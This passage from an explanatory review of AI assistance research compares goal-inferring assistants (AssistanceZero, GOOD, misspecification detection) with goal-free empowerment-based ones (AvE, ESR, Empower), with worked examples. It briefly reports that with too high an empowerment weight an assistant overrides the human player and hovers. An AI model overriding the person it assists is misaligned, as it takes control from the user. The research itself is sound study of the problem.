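The test houses came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a person wanted to build a ship. The assistant could represent a ship, because it can give a probability to any block anywhere, but after training on houses it would probably treat a ship as very unlikely.

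Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant that imitates human assistants. To make this last assistant, the researchers trained a network to predict a builder's actions without seeing the design, much as code-completion software predicts a programmer's next lines. They then trained it further on recordings of an expert player helping others.

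With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than they did alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitating assistant. A simulated human, more capable than the earlier one, needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

None of these competing methods was goal-free. The experiments show that goal inference can work with an enormous number of goals, which contradicts the general scaling argument, but they don't show that it works better than increasing the person's empowerment would have in the same game. Some of AssistanceZero's 27% may have come from help that a goal-free assistant could also have given, such as digging foundations.

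### Mistaken models of the person

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of how people act and compared them with real players. Two learned to build by maximizing reward, and one of these approximates noisy rationality. Three imitate recordings of 18 games by five people. The other three combine imitation with planning. The table shows four of the eight. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts the actions of people playing alone.

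| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-maximizing (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The noisily rational model built about three times as much as real people in the first three minutes and predicted their actions worst. The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing models helped least, and those trained with a mixture of imitation and planning helped most. The possible houses were the same in every case, so a wrong model of the person can make an assistant much less useful, however many goals there are.

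Laidlaw and colleagues had told the players what to build, so when they made these models they knew both the goal and the behavior and could learn how one leads to the other. An assistant in ordinary use sees only the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't settle what a person wants.

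One model describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner, which includes all of the person's biases and limitations, turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so any behavior is compatible with any reward function.

Someone who always uses the stairs instead of the elevator may want exercise and act sensibly to get it. She may instead hate exercise and reliably do the opposite of what would suit her, or she may have no preference and would take the stairs whatever she wanted. All three explanations predict the same behavior, but an assistant would have a reason to clear the stairs if the first were true and to hold the elevator if the second were.

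The second explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes very little extra code, because the program only has to reverse the reward function and the planner. An explanation in which the person wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she is doing at each moment, can be even shorter, because the program only needs to describe her behavior.

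A sensible explanation has to contain more because it separates what the person wants from her mistakes. For example, it must specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price she would pay for chocolate, and separately for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued this informally but did not prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

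More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This problem differs from the ambiguity about the walker who avoids the cliff edge. If she is rational, watching her choose between other paths could show how much she minds the edge, though it could not show that she is rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. An assistant that makes no assumptions about the person can't rule out that reward function, because it is compatible with everything the person has done.

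However, this problem arises even with only two candidate goals, such as wanting exercise and wanting to avoid it, and adding a million more doesn't change the reasoning. Designers deal with it by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. One such assumption, noisy rationality, rules out a person who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. People must make similar assumptions about one another, because they often agree about who is acting irrationally. These assumptions can lead a goal-inferring assistant to a sensible answer, but it can't check them by watching the person for longer.

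### Noticing that no candidate fits

The true goal may also be missing from the candidate set, and Bayes' rule alone won't reveal this. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because she wants it farther from her. The robot's possible reward functions include distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot wrongly learns that she wants the cup closer to the table.

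Bobu and colleagues noticed that a push of this kind is an inefficient way to lower the arm. Their robot calculates the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about, and compares it with the actual push, $u_H$:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, and she pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 3 downwards. Pushing straight down with a force of 3 would have brought the arm just as close to the table, so $\hat{\beta}$ is 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If her sideways force had been only 0.5, $\hat{\beta}$ would have been 4. A high value suggests that she meant to change the distance from the table, and a low one that she meant something missing from the robot's model. The robot uses earlier examples of relevant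 and irrelevant pushes to convert $\hat{\beta}$ into a probability that the push was relevant, and the lower that probability, the less it learns from the push.

They first recorded 12 people correcting a robot arm. $\hat{\beta}$ was significantly higher for corrections of things the robot knew about than for corrections of things it didn't know about (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, each using both the new method and a standard one that learns from every correction. The new method kept the robot's movements closer to what the person wanted when the robot didn't know about the fault (p = 0.001), but the methods didn't differ significantly when it did.

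Participants reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they were not significantly more likely to think that the robot had done the task the way they wanted. The approach is therefore limited, since a robot can avoid a wrong conclusion without finding the right one. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extends the idea to demonstrations and has the same limitation.

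Once an assistant detects that no candidate fits, it can ask the person, carry on as before, or switch from goal inference to a goal-free method such as empowerment. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-inferring assistant could have recovered from its failures by switching to empowerment, because the person gains more options when the assistant moves the block off the square she is waiting to enter.

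### Letting a language model propose the goals

Designers can also let the candidate set change during a conversation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system in which language models add possible goals to a list as the person talks and remove those that come to seem unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) later formalized the idea as the open-universe assistance game in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. In this game, the person has a set of goals whose number and content can change, rather than one fixed θ, and the reward is the number of current goals satisfied. Someone might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add later that it must not contain dairy.

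The GOOD method (goals from open-ended dialogue) uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each exchange. In one version, the model then judges which of each pair of sets is more likely given the conversation. Each win adds two points to a set's $\alpha$ and each loss adds two to its $\beta$, with a separate rule for ties. The set's score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so a set with three wins and one loss scores 0.75. Unlike the probabilities in Bayes' rule, the scores of the different sets don't have to add up to 1. The assistant acts on sets whose scores are high and stable enough, and can ask about the others.

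Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, they gave the method 20 candidates, made by rewording each of the five possible answers four ways. Pairwise comparison picked a correct candidate every time, while asking a model for its choice or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the language model had to produce ten candidates itself, which might not include the right one, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Models that didn't list any goals scored 36.7% when they answered directly from the question and 33.3% when they answered from a summary of it.

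The method is very good at recognizing the right goal on a list it is given, but much less good when it has to generate the list. Using a language model means designers don't have to specify every goal in advance, but the model can still leave out the one that matters. The test was also small, with thirty questions, and questions with fixed answers are a rough substitute for what people want.

They also compared GOOD with systems that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, without tracking goals explicitly. The tasks were grocery shopping, household tasks for a simulated robot, and programming. In each area, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the other systems on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This standard favors GOOD because they tried several configurations. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, although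 human raters ranked the methods similarly in a small check. The gaps were smallest for shopping, where many different carts could satisfy the same person. None of the other systems used a goal-free objective such as empowerment, so these results leave the same question open as the Minecraft experiments.

Explicit assistance games remain rare in work on large language models. Developers usually train language models as assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant is trained to score well with that model. The assistant doesn't have to keep an explicit belief about what its user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings because planning under uncertainty seemed intractable and because the assistant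 needs an accurate model of how people respond to it. Ma and colleagues don't claim that GOOD finds the best action or settles on the right goals, since exact inference in their game is also intractable.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how their approach could extend to language models. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

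## How an assistant can help without inferring a goal

An assistant that doesn't estimate the person's goal still needs something to maximize. Most researchers have chosen a measure of the person's control over what happens next, because they reason that someone with more control can get more of the things she might want. Their methods differ in how they define control and in what the assistant has to know to estimate it.

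### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the best-known measure, though not for assistants. They wanted one utility function that could guide any animal or robot, so that designers wouldn't have to invent a new one for each task. They noticed that many things agents pursue give them more options, as money does for a person and higher status does for a chimpanzee choosing a mate.

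Counting the available actions is a poor way to measure an agent's control. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result controls nothing, and an action that works every time gives more control than one with unpredictable results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to information theory, which studies how much a received message reveals about the one sent. In their version, the agent's next $n$ actions are the message sent, the world is the channel that carries it, and what the agent senses $n$ steps later is the message received.

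The calculation uses entropy, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. The mutual information between the action sequence $A$ and the final state $S$ is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Empowerment is the largest value that this can take over all the ways of choosing action sequences:

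$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it depends on the person's situation and not on her behavior. Someone in an open field has high empowerment even if she never moves.

Suppose a person can steer a wheelchair left or right, and it always goes the way she chooses. There are two possible outcomes and no uncertainty once she has chosen, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the chair goes the wrong way one time in ten, she can still reach both sides, but her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after her choice. If it goes the wrong way half the time, her empowerment is zero.

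The formula also assumes that she commits to the whole sequence of actions at the start. A real person would notice a wrong turn and correct it, so the formula may underestimate her control.

### A trapped person on a grid

When actions have no random effects, $H(S \mid A)$ is zero, and $H(S)$ is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for an endless grid on which an agent can step to any of the four neighboring cells or stay put. The agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5$ for one step and $\log_2 13$ for two.

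In one of the experiments by Du and colleagues, a person on a grid like this one has heavy blocks on all four sides. She can only stay where she is, so her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ over any number of steps. An assistant then pushes the block above her up one cell. She can now step into the gap and go left or right from there, which gives her 2 cells within one step, 4 within two and 8 within three.

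| Steps allowed | Trapped | One block moved | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 3 | 0 bits | 3 bits | 4.64 bits |

The assistant has freed her without knowing where she wants to go. But moving the block below her would have increased her empowerment by just as many bits, even if her goal were directly above, so maximizing empowerment gives the assistant no reason to open the side nearest her goal.

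The result also depends on what counts as a state. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the grid that the agent could push. If the state included the box's position, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because the agent could bring about different combinations of its position and the box's. If the state included only the agent's position, the box did not affect empowerment. A designer who applies empowerment to assistance therefore has to decide which changes in the world matter, and that decision can favor some goals over others.

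The computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent with five actions can choose among 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten. On a simple grid without randomness, a program can avoid most of this work by counting the cells the agent can reach. When actions have random effects, the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the channel capacity, but *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that this quickly becomes infeasible for longer sequences. The paper proposes sampling some of the sequences instead, a method Du and colleagues adapted for assistance.

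### AvE: rewarding the assistant for the person's empowerment

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the assistant's own reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ is the person's. The first term covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the reward for each bit of the person's empowerment. The assistant learns a policy by reinforcement learning, treating the person's behavior as part of the environment.

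Suppose that pushing a block uses energy, which lowers the assistant's reward by 1, but raises the person's empowerment by 3 bits. With $c_{\text{emp}} = 0.1$, the extra empowerment adds only 0.3 to the reward per step, but it does so at every step for as long as the person stays free. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, these additions total 3, which is more than the 1 lost by pushing the block.

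Du and colleagues estimated empowerment almost directly on their small grids. Their program simulates 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct final arrangements of the person and the blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count. It needs the rule that the person can move into any free neighboring cell, but it doesn't need her policy or goal.

Counting final positions doesn't work when positions are continuous, because almost every trajectory ends somewhere slightly different. For the game in which an assistant helps a player land a spacecraft, Du and colleagues therefore calculated the variance of the lander's final positions across ten short runs, simulated from each state with random actions. If the runs end far apart, the assistant gets a large bonus. A lander that is about to crash would end up in almost the same place whichever thrusters fired, so the bonus would be small.

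However, variance does not always rise and fall with empowerment. If a person can end up at −1 or 1 on a line, with equal probability, the variance is 1 and the count gives 1 bit. If she can also end up at 0, with all three positions equally likely, she has more options and the count rises to 1.58 bits, but the variance falls to 0.67. Variance can also be high when the person has no control, for example if gusts of wind scatter the lander whatever she does. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute works only if randomness is weak compared with the effects of actions and similar in every state.

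Du and colleagues tried values of $c_{\text{emp}}$ from 0.00001 to 10 for the lander, and 0.001 worked best. If the value is too high, the assistant tends to override the player and hover. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, thought its main weakness was that the evidence for the new reward term's effects came from two domains with very small action spaces. The lander has only six actions, and Du and colleagues agree that their sampling would take more computation with more actions.

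The lander experiment is also less goal-free than the grid experiment. The assistant's original reward depends on landing at the correct site. The assistant can't see the site, but it remembers the player's last 20 inputs, and Du and colleagues write that reinforcement learning will implicitly try to infer the goal from them. So this experiment tests whether adding empowerment helps an assistant that already has a reason to infer the goal, not whether empowerment can replace goal inference.

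### Measuring how much choice another agent has

Computing empowerment exactly requires a list of the person's possible actions and a way to simulate their effects. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted an assistant that could learn to help another agent, the leader, just by watching. The assistant chooses its policy to maximize the discounted sum of the choice available to the leader, $\sum_t \gamma^t C_L(s_t)$, and they propose three ways to measure $C_L$.

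Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, so it also reflects how likely each state is. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It is the quickest to compute, but it covers only one step, and it equals one-step entropic choice only if different actions lead to different states.

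All three measures depend on how the leader actually behaves, whereas empowerment depends on the best possible way of choosing actions. Suppose a leader can reach four cells and goes to one of them 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. Her discrete choice is 4. Her entropic choice is 1.36 bits, although it would be 2 bits if she went to all four equally often. If she always went to the same cell, her discrete choice would be 1 and her entropic choice 0, even though she could still reach the other cells. These measures can therefore understate the options of someone who knows what she wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the extreme case by assuming that the leader is noisily rational, so she sometimes takes worse actions.

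This assumption also lets the leader's preferences affect the measure that the assistant maximizes, even though the assistant never receives her reward function. If she has two actions of equal value, a noisily rational leader picks each half the time, and her immediate choice is 1 bit. If β = 1 and one action is better by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and her immediate choice falls to 0.84 bits. If it is better by 5, her immediate choice is only 0.06 bits. In one of their games, pursuers chase the leader, and her immediate choice is low when they are close behind her and higher when she has several ways to escape.

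Entropic choice also differs from empowerment because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. A person whose wheelchair turns the wrong way half the time has an entropic choice of 1 bit and an empowerment of zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that the two quantities agree when actions have no random effects and empowerment is calculated with the leader's own policy instead of the maximum over policies.

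The assistant's own movements cause another problem, because the state of the world includes the assistant's position. Suppose the leader has two equally likely destinations, which is 1 bit, while the assistant wanders at random among four cells, which is another 2 bits. The entropy of the whole state is 3 bits, so the assistant could raise its score by wandering more. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate the entropy given the assistant's actions:

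$$EC^n_L(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A_A^{t:t+n-1}, \pi_L, s_t)$$

where $A_A^{t:t+n-1}$ is the assistant's action sequence and $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy. The result is 1 bit however much the assistant moves around. They suspect that AvE behaved inconsistently in their own tests because its estimate mixes the empowerment of the two agents.

How well the assistant helps also depends on the look-ahead $n$ and the assistant's discount factor. A door five steps from the leader can't affect a measure that looks three steps ahead, although an assistant that values later rewards may still learn to open it. With short look-aheads and heavy discounting, their assistant failed to open a door that the leader needed.

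Franzmeyer and colleagues designed their measures so that an assistant could estimate them from observed state changes. But in their two larger environments, they calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy to keep estimation errors from affecting the results. An assistant would not know a real person's policy, so those experiments test the objective more than they test learning by observation.

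### ESR: the effect of the actions that the person takes

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the maximum an agent could achieve, from effective empowerment, the amount it achieves by behaving in a particular way. In the paper's example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top, where it could take many paths down. An agent that maximizes effective empowerment goes down the hill, taking a different path for each of its skills.

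*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a form of effective empowerment as the assistant's objective. The method is called ESR (empowerment via successor representations). It measures how much the person's current action $a^H_t$ reveals about a future state $s^+$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The future state comes from a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely than distant ones. With γ = 0.9, the average is about ten steps. The sum gives the assistant a reason to act now so that the person's actions will have more influence later.

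Suppose a person at a junction turns left or right equally often. If we sample a future state at random after a left turn, she is in the library 80% of the time and in the café 20% of the time. After a right turn, the figures are reversed. An observer who sees her turn can partly predict where she will be, and the mutual information between her turn and her future location is 0.28 bits. If the assistant clears both paths so that left always leads to the library and right always leads to the café, the mutual information rises to 1 bit.

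If a person always turns left at a junction, the mutual information there is zero because her action is predictable, and clearing the path to the café won't change that. Potential empowerment would count that path as an option whether or not she ever used it. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment therefore helps with things the person actually does, which is an advantage if many options are useless. But it has less reason to open a path that she avoids only because it is blocked.

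To calculate the mutual information directly, the assistant would need to know the person's policy and predict every possible future. ESR instead trains neural networks to produce three representations, which are lists of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state together with both players' actions.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ represents the same state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's action.
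- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a future state.

The networks learn these through contrastive training. A program takes, say, 100 moments from recorded interactions, along with a future state that followed each one, and the networks learn to match them up. Training raises the inner product of a moment and its own future (multiply the lists number by number, then add up the results) relative to its inner products with the other 99 futures. After enough training, each inner product shows how much more likely a future is than usual:

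$$\phi(s, a^R, a^H)^\top \psi(s^+) = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{C_1\, P(s^+)}$$

$$\phi'(s, a^R)^\top \psi(s^+) = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}{C_2\, P(s^+)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $P(s^+)$, the overall frequency of the future state, and gives the assistant's reward:

$$r = \left(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\right)^\top \psi(s^+) = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \log\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

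At the junction, before the assistant clears the paths, suppose that the library makes up 10% of all the future states in the data. Once the person has turned left, the library is eight times as likely as usual, so the first inner product is $\log_2 8 = 3$ if the constants are 1. An observer who hasn't seen her turn would consider the library five times as likely as usual, so the second is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$. If she ends up in the library, the assistant's reward is the difference, 0.68. If she turns left and ends up in the café, the reward is −1.32. These rewards average 0.28, which is the mutual information. The unknown constants shift every reward by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

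Throughout training, the assistant repeatedly acts alongside the person, stores what happened, updates the representations, and uses the new rewards to improve its policy. It needs no simulator or task reward, but it has to see the person's actions as well as their results, and ESR assumes that both players share the same state. The assistant also learns by trial and error while working with the person. This is easy to arrange with a simulated human, but a real person would have to put up with a poor assistant while it learned.

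*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves a connection between effective empowerment and the person's average reward, under strong assumptions about what people want.

### Empower: finishing the obvious part of a text

A programmer may accept a long suggestion from a code-writing assistant and then spend time fixing the one part it got wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant on existing programs and needs no ratings of its suggestions.

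A training example starts with a complete program, cut at a random point. The text before the cut is the state, and the text after it is what the programmer went on to write. A language model calculates how likely that continuation is, one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol). The assistant then learns to produce the longest piece of the continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

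where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens and $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's probability for them. The threshold η is a number that the designer chooses. With η = 0.32, the whole piece must have a probability above 80%. With η = 4, anything above 6.25% is enough.

For example, take a short program that reads a list of prices and prints the lowest, and cut it in the middle of the first line:

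```python
prices = [int(x) for x in input().
```

The programmer went on to write:

```python
split()]
prices.sort()
print(prices[0])
```

The next table uses invented probabilities for each token.

| Next token | Its probability | Probability of the piece so far | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| `split` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `()` | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| `]` | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| new line | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
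| `prices` | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.48 |
| `.sort` | 0.50 | 0.089 | 3.48 |
| `()` | 0.98 | 0.088 | 3.51 |
| new line | 0.95 | 0.083 | 3.59 |
| `print` | 0.30 | 0.025 | 5.32 |

With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the first line and stop. Anyone who had written that much would almost certainly have finished it the same way, but the next line could sort the prices, add them up or do something else. With η = 4, the assistant also learns to suggest sorting the prices, a decision the programmer might have wanted to make herself. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 in their study with people, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer 4. The designer therefore decides how far the assistant goes before it leaves a choice to the person.

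A long run of obvious text also reaches the threshold. If every token has a probability of 99%, the piece ends after 22 tokens at η = 0.32 and after 275 at η = 4, even if the programmer has made no decision by then.

Ellis and colleagues relate this rule to the effective empowerment of the person's next token. Its mutual information with the later text can't exceed the entropy of the token itself:

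$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Empower estimates this entropy as the negative log-likelihood of the one token the programmer wrote. If the token was easy to predict, she had little influence over the program by writing it, so the assistant might as well write it for her. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give her much influence. An unusual variable name may have no effect on what the program does, yet it counts as a decision under this rule. The assistant also doesn't calculate how much influence the programmer will have after it stops. Empower assumes that skipping the predictable text will bring her to a point where her next action matters more.

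The model that estimates the probabilities is given only the code so far, not the description of the programming problem. If it were also given the description, it might assign high probability to the whole solution, and the assistant would learn to write more of it. A stronger model might also predict more of the program with confidence, so the same value of η could produce longer suggestions.

The programs used for training were solutions to 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Another language model wrote the solutions, so the "human" text in these experiments was artificial.

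Empower doesn't assign explicit probabilities to goals, but it does predict what the person will write next, which can depend on what she seems to be trying to do. This makes it similar to the assistant in the Minecraft experiments that predicts a builder's next actions without access to the design. The main difference is that Empower also learns when to stop.

### What each method needs to know

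None of these methods requires a candidate set, but each needs other information that may be hard to get. A simulator is easy to provide for a board game and much harder for a kitchen. ESR doesn't need a simulator because it practices with the person. Empower doesn't need that practice because it learns from existing text, but this limits it to activities that leave a written record or something similar. The table lists these requirements. "Past text" means material written before the assistant meets the person.

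| Method | Person's actions | World model | Past text | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empowerment | Possible actions only | Yes | No | No |
| AvE on the grid | Possible moves only | Yes, a simulator | No | Not needed |
| AvE for the lander | Yes, the last 20 inputs | Yes, a simulator | No | Yes, for landing at the right site |
| Discrete or entropic choice | No, only changes of state | Learned from observation | No | No |
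| Immediate choice, as tested | Yes, the probability of each action | No | No | No |
| ESR | Yes, while practicing together | No | No | No |
| Empower | Only the text so far | A language model that predicts text | Yes | No |

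## What goal-free methods assume about goals and where they go wrong

Goal-free assistants maximize some measure of a person's control. Any such measure gives some futures more weight than others, and those weights work like an unstated assumption about the person's goals.

### Equal weight for every outcome

On a deterministic grid, a person who can reach $k$ cells has empowerment $\log k$. If her goal is equally likely to be any of the grid's $N$ cells, the chance that she can reach it is $k/N$. Both numbers rise with $k$. In a single choice between two actions whose results are certain, an assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore picks the same action as a goal-inferring assistant that starts with equal probabilities for all cells and never updates them.

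The two can differ when results are uncertain. Suppose one action leaves her with 4 reachable cells for certain, and another leaves her with either 1 or 9, each half the time. The second action gives her more reachable cells on average, 5 rather than 4, but it averages only 1.58 bits, while the first is worth 2. The logarithm makes the assistant avoid risk for her, whether or not she wants it to.

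The weights also depend on how the designer divides the world. If the map splits a kitchen into 20 cells and a bedroom into 5, the kitchen counts four times as much.

A more direct target would be the person's average ability to reach her goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They propose a measure that does. For each possible goal $g$, which is a set of states the person might want, they compute $C^g$, her chance of reaching it, discounted for delay. Her power is then

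$$I = \log_2 \sum_g (C^g)^{\zeta}$$

The number ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favors reliability. At ζ = 1, two goals she can each reach half the time together count as much as one she can reach for certain. At ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider the natural choice, the two goals together count half as much as the certain one.

Empowerment and average ability can rank the same two situations differently. In the first, a person can always reach either of two rooms, but two other rooms are locked. In the second, all four rooms are open, but she reaches the room she is trying for only 70% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other three at random.

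| Measure | Two rooms, always | Four rooms, 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.64 bits |
| Chance of reaching a room picked at random | 50% | 70% |
| Power at ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.49 bits |
| Power at ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits |

If she is equally likely to want any of the rooms, the second situation suits her better, but an assistant that maximizes empowerment would choose the first. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the designer makes that choice explicitly by setting ζ, and the ranking changes at a ζ of about 1.94.

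Their measure still needs a list of possible goals. They require only that every state belongs to at least one goal, so a designer could list one travel goal or fifty. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham rejected treating each final state as a separate goal, partly because the measure would then behave badly whenever someone refined the model of the world, as in the kitchen example.

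### A theorem that connects empowerment to reward

The main formal argument that empowerment helps people get what they want comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced ESR. The paper considers a noisily rational person whose reward function comes from a known distribution. Let $J$ be the reward she obtains on average over that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be her effective empowerment, measured here with natural logarithms. Theorem 3.1 states that if γ is close enough to 1, then

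$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where β is her reliability and $e$ is about 2.718. Turned around, this puts a floor under her average reward: $J$ is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. With an effective empowerment of 0.04 and β = 5, the floor is 0.11. With β = 20 it is 0.03, so for the same empowerment the theorem promises less to a more reliable person.

The theorem has two main assumptions besides noisy rationality and a long horizon. The first, which the paper calls skill coverage, is that each reward function divides a fixed amount of value among all the states, and every way of dividing it is equally likely. The values are then shifted to average zero.

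This is a rather specific assumption about what people want, though it may sound neutral. Most random divisions spread the value thinly. With ten states, only about 2% of these reward functions give more than half of the value to a single state. With 25 states, as on a five-by-five grid, about one in 670,000 does. Under this assumption, someone who only wants to get through door C would be extremely unusual. The paper notes that the argument also works for other distributions, but that in general the objective then needs a correction term favoring the states people are more likely to want. A designer would have to know something about people's goals to supply that term.

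The second assumption is ergodicity, which here means that the person and the assistant can eventually reach every state from any starting point. A video game that keeps restarting from random positions satisfies this automatically, but much of life doesn't. For example, a person who has broken a hip can't return to every state she was in before. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible accidents, where an assistant's effect on a person's control may matter most.

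The proof has three steps.

1. It first shows that the person's actions carry no more information about the distant future than they carry about her reward function. This is where it uses ergodicity and the long horizon. Where she starts eventually stops mattering, and what remains is the pattern of her behavior, which depends on her reward. A left turn today says little directly about where she will be next year. But it suggests that she likes the library, and someone who likes the library will probably still be going there.

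2. It then limits how much her actions can reveal about her reward, using noisy rationality. A person who chooses among $k$ actions at random has an entropy of $\log k$. If the actions have values between 0 and 1, a noisily rational person's entropy is at least $\log k - (\beta/e)^2$. Her choice therefore can't reveal more than $(\beta/e)^2$.

3. Finally, it replaces this fixed limit with one that depends on how well she does, $(\beta J/e)^2$. The idea is that someone whose actions reveal her preferences must be doing better than she would by acting at random. Taking the square root gives the theorem.

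None of these steps explicitly uses the skill coverage assumption, but the second and third rely on values lying between 0 and 1, and that scale comes from the assumption.

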